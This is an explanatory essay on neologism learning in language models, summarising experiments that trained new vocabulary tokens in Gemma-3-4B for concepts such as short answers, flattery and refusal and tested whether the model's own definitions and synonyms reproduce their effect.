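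In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested a way to teach such words to Gemma-3-4B, a small language model. They added one token to its vocabulary and initially gave it the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "single". To each of 700 questions, they added a request that used the new word to ask for an answer showing the concept. They paired each question with answers that showed the concept and ordinary answers that didn't. Training made the answers that showed the concept more likely by changing only the new word's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the word.

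In this version, the model can read the new word but can't write it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also trains the output side, using questions about the concept. That should make the word more useful in conversation, but any definition the model gives is less surprising because the training already covers the word's meaning.

To find out how Gemma interpreted a word, Hewitt and colleagues asked it for synonyms or gave it a twelve-question survey. Another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the survey answers into one instruction. The researchers then replaced the new word with a synonym or this instruction and measured the effect:

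$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{ordinary score}}{\text{score of the training examples} - \text{ordinary score}}$$

The table shows the results for seven concepts.

| Concept | New word | Definition from the survey | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
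| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |

On average, the definitions closed 83% of the gap, while the words themselves closed 92%. It's impressive that Gemma could define these words at all, because it had never trained on a description of any of them.

However, a definition can work without being accurate. The training examples for "wrong answer" came from a request for factually wrong or otherwise incorrect answers. Gemma's definition recommended incomplete sentences, misspellings and "a random string of characters". A judge would rate such replies as wrong, which helps explain the score of 127%. Comparing the answers produced by the word and by its definition would be a stricter test than comparing their scores.

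### The "lack" answer

In an early experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the word it had learned for single-sentence answers. Gemma's response described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" as a synonym. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the synonym had seemed like a mistake. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed about 65% of the gap. The same request also reduced Gemini-2.5-Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4.

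Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Strange requests don't shorten answers in general, since asking for "a record answer" left the average at 42.8 sentences. But the researchers relied on their own sense of which words were surprising, and other people might guess that a "lack answer" leaves things out. Gemma and Gemini are also both Google models, so testing another company's model would better show how widely the meaning is shared.

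Some of the odd synonyms may partly reflect the word each new word started from, rather than what the model learned. The new word for frequent use of "like" started from the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "solitary", "lone" and "single". These synonyms barely affected Gemma's use of "like". The new word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". Repeating the training from several starting words would help separate the starting word's influence from what the model learned.

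### Are ordinary words enough?

The success of Gemma's definitions supports the view that enough ordinary words can convey any concept. But the experiment is weak evidence about concepts that nobody has named, because people had chosen all seven concepts and each was easy to describe in a sentence. NLAs also leave the question open, because the 20–40% of the variance they don't explain could be due to limited training or short descriptions rather than to anything that English can't express.

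Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that a description may exist for any concept, though it might be long and cumbersome. They argue that people need short words to think and talk efficiently. Someone without the word "house" could describe one each time, but would find it hard to form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument for coining words, but it doesn't show that existing vocabulary can't express a machine's concepts, which is what their paper's title suggests.

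A better case for learning from examples comes from a concept that is easy to define but hard for a reader to recognize. Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word to mean answers that Gemini rates as more probable than a reference answer. With five examples in its prompt, Gemma produced a suitable answer 28% of the time. With the new word, which it had learned from many more examples, it did so 67% of the time. The researchers didn't compare the word with a detailed description of what such answers have in common, so a good enough description might have worked too.

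Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also tried to capture one of a model's own standards. They trained a new word on Gemma's own answers, using those it rated highest and lowest. When they asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma's average rating was 3.8, and when they asked for the opposite, it was 3.2. Gemma gives most answers a 4 out of 5, which leaves little room for a larger difference. The experiment also showed people that Gemma often gives refusals its lowest ratings, since the requests for bad answers could produce refusals.

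A new word doesn't explain anything to a person who hasn't seen what it covers. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts learned them from example positions, without names or definitions. A researcher could give a familiar broad category, coin a word for a narrower concept within it, and provide examples that fall just inside and just outside the narrower concept.

Researchers could test how much the examples add by comparing how well people predict a feature's response when given the best available description, labelled examples, or both. If people given both still did better than people given only the description, after writers had repeatedly improved it, that would be good evidence that people need examples to learn some of a machine's distinctions.
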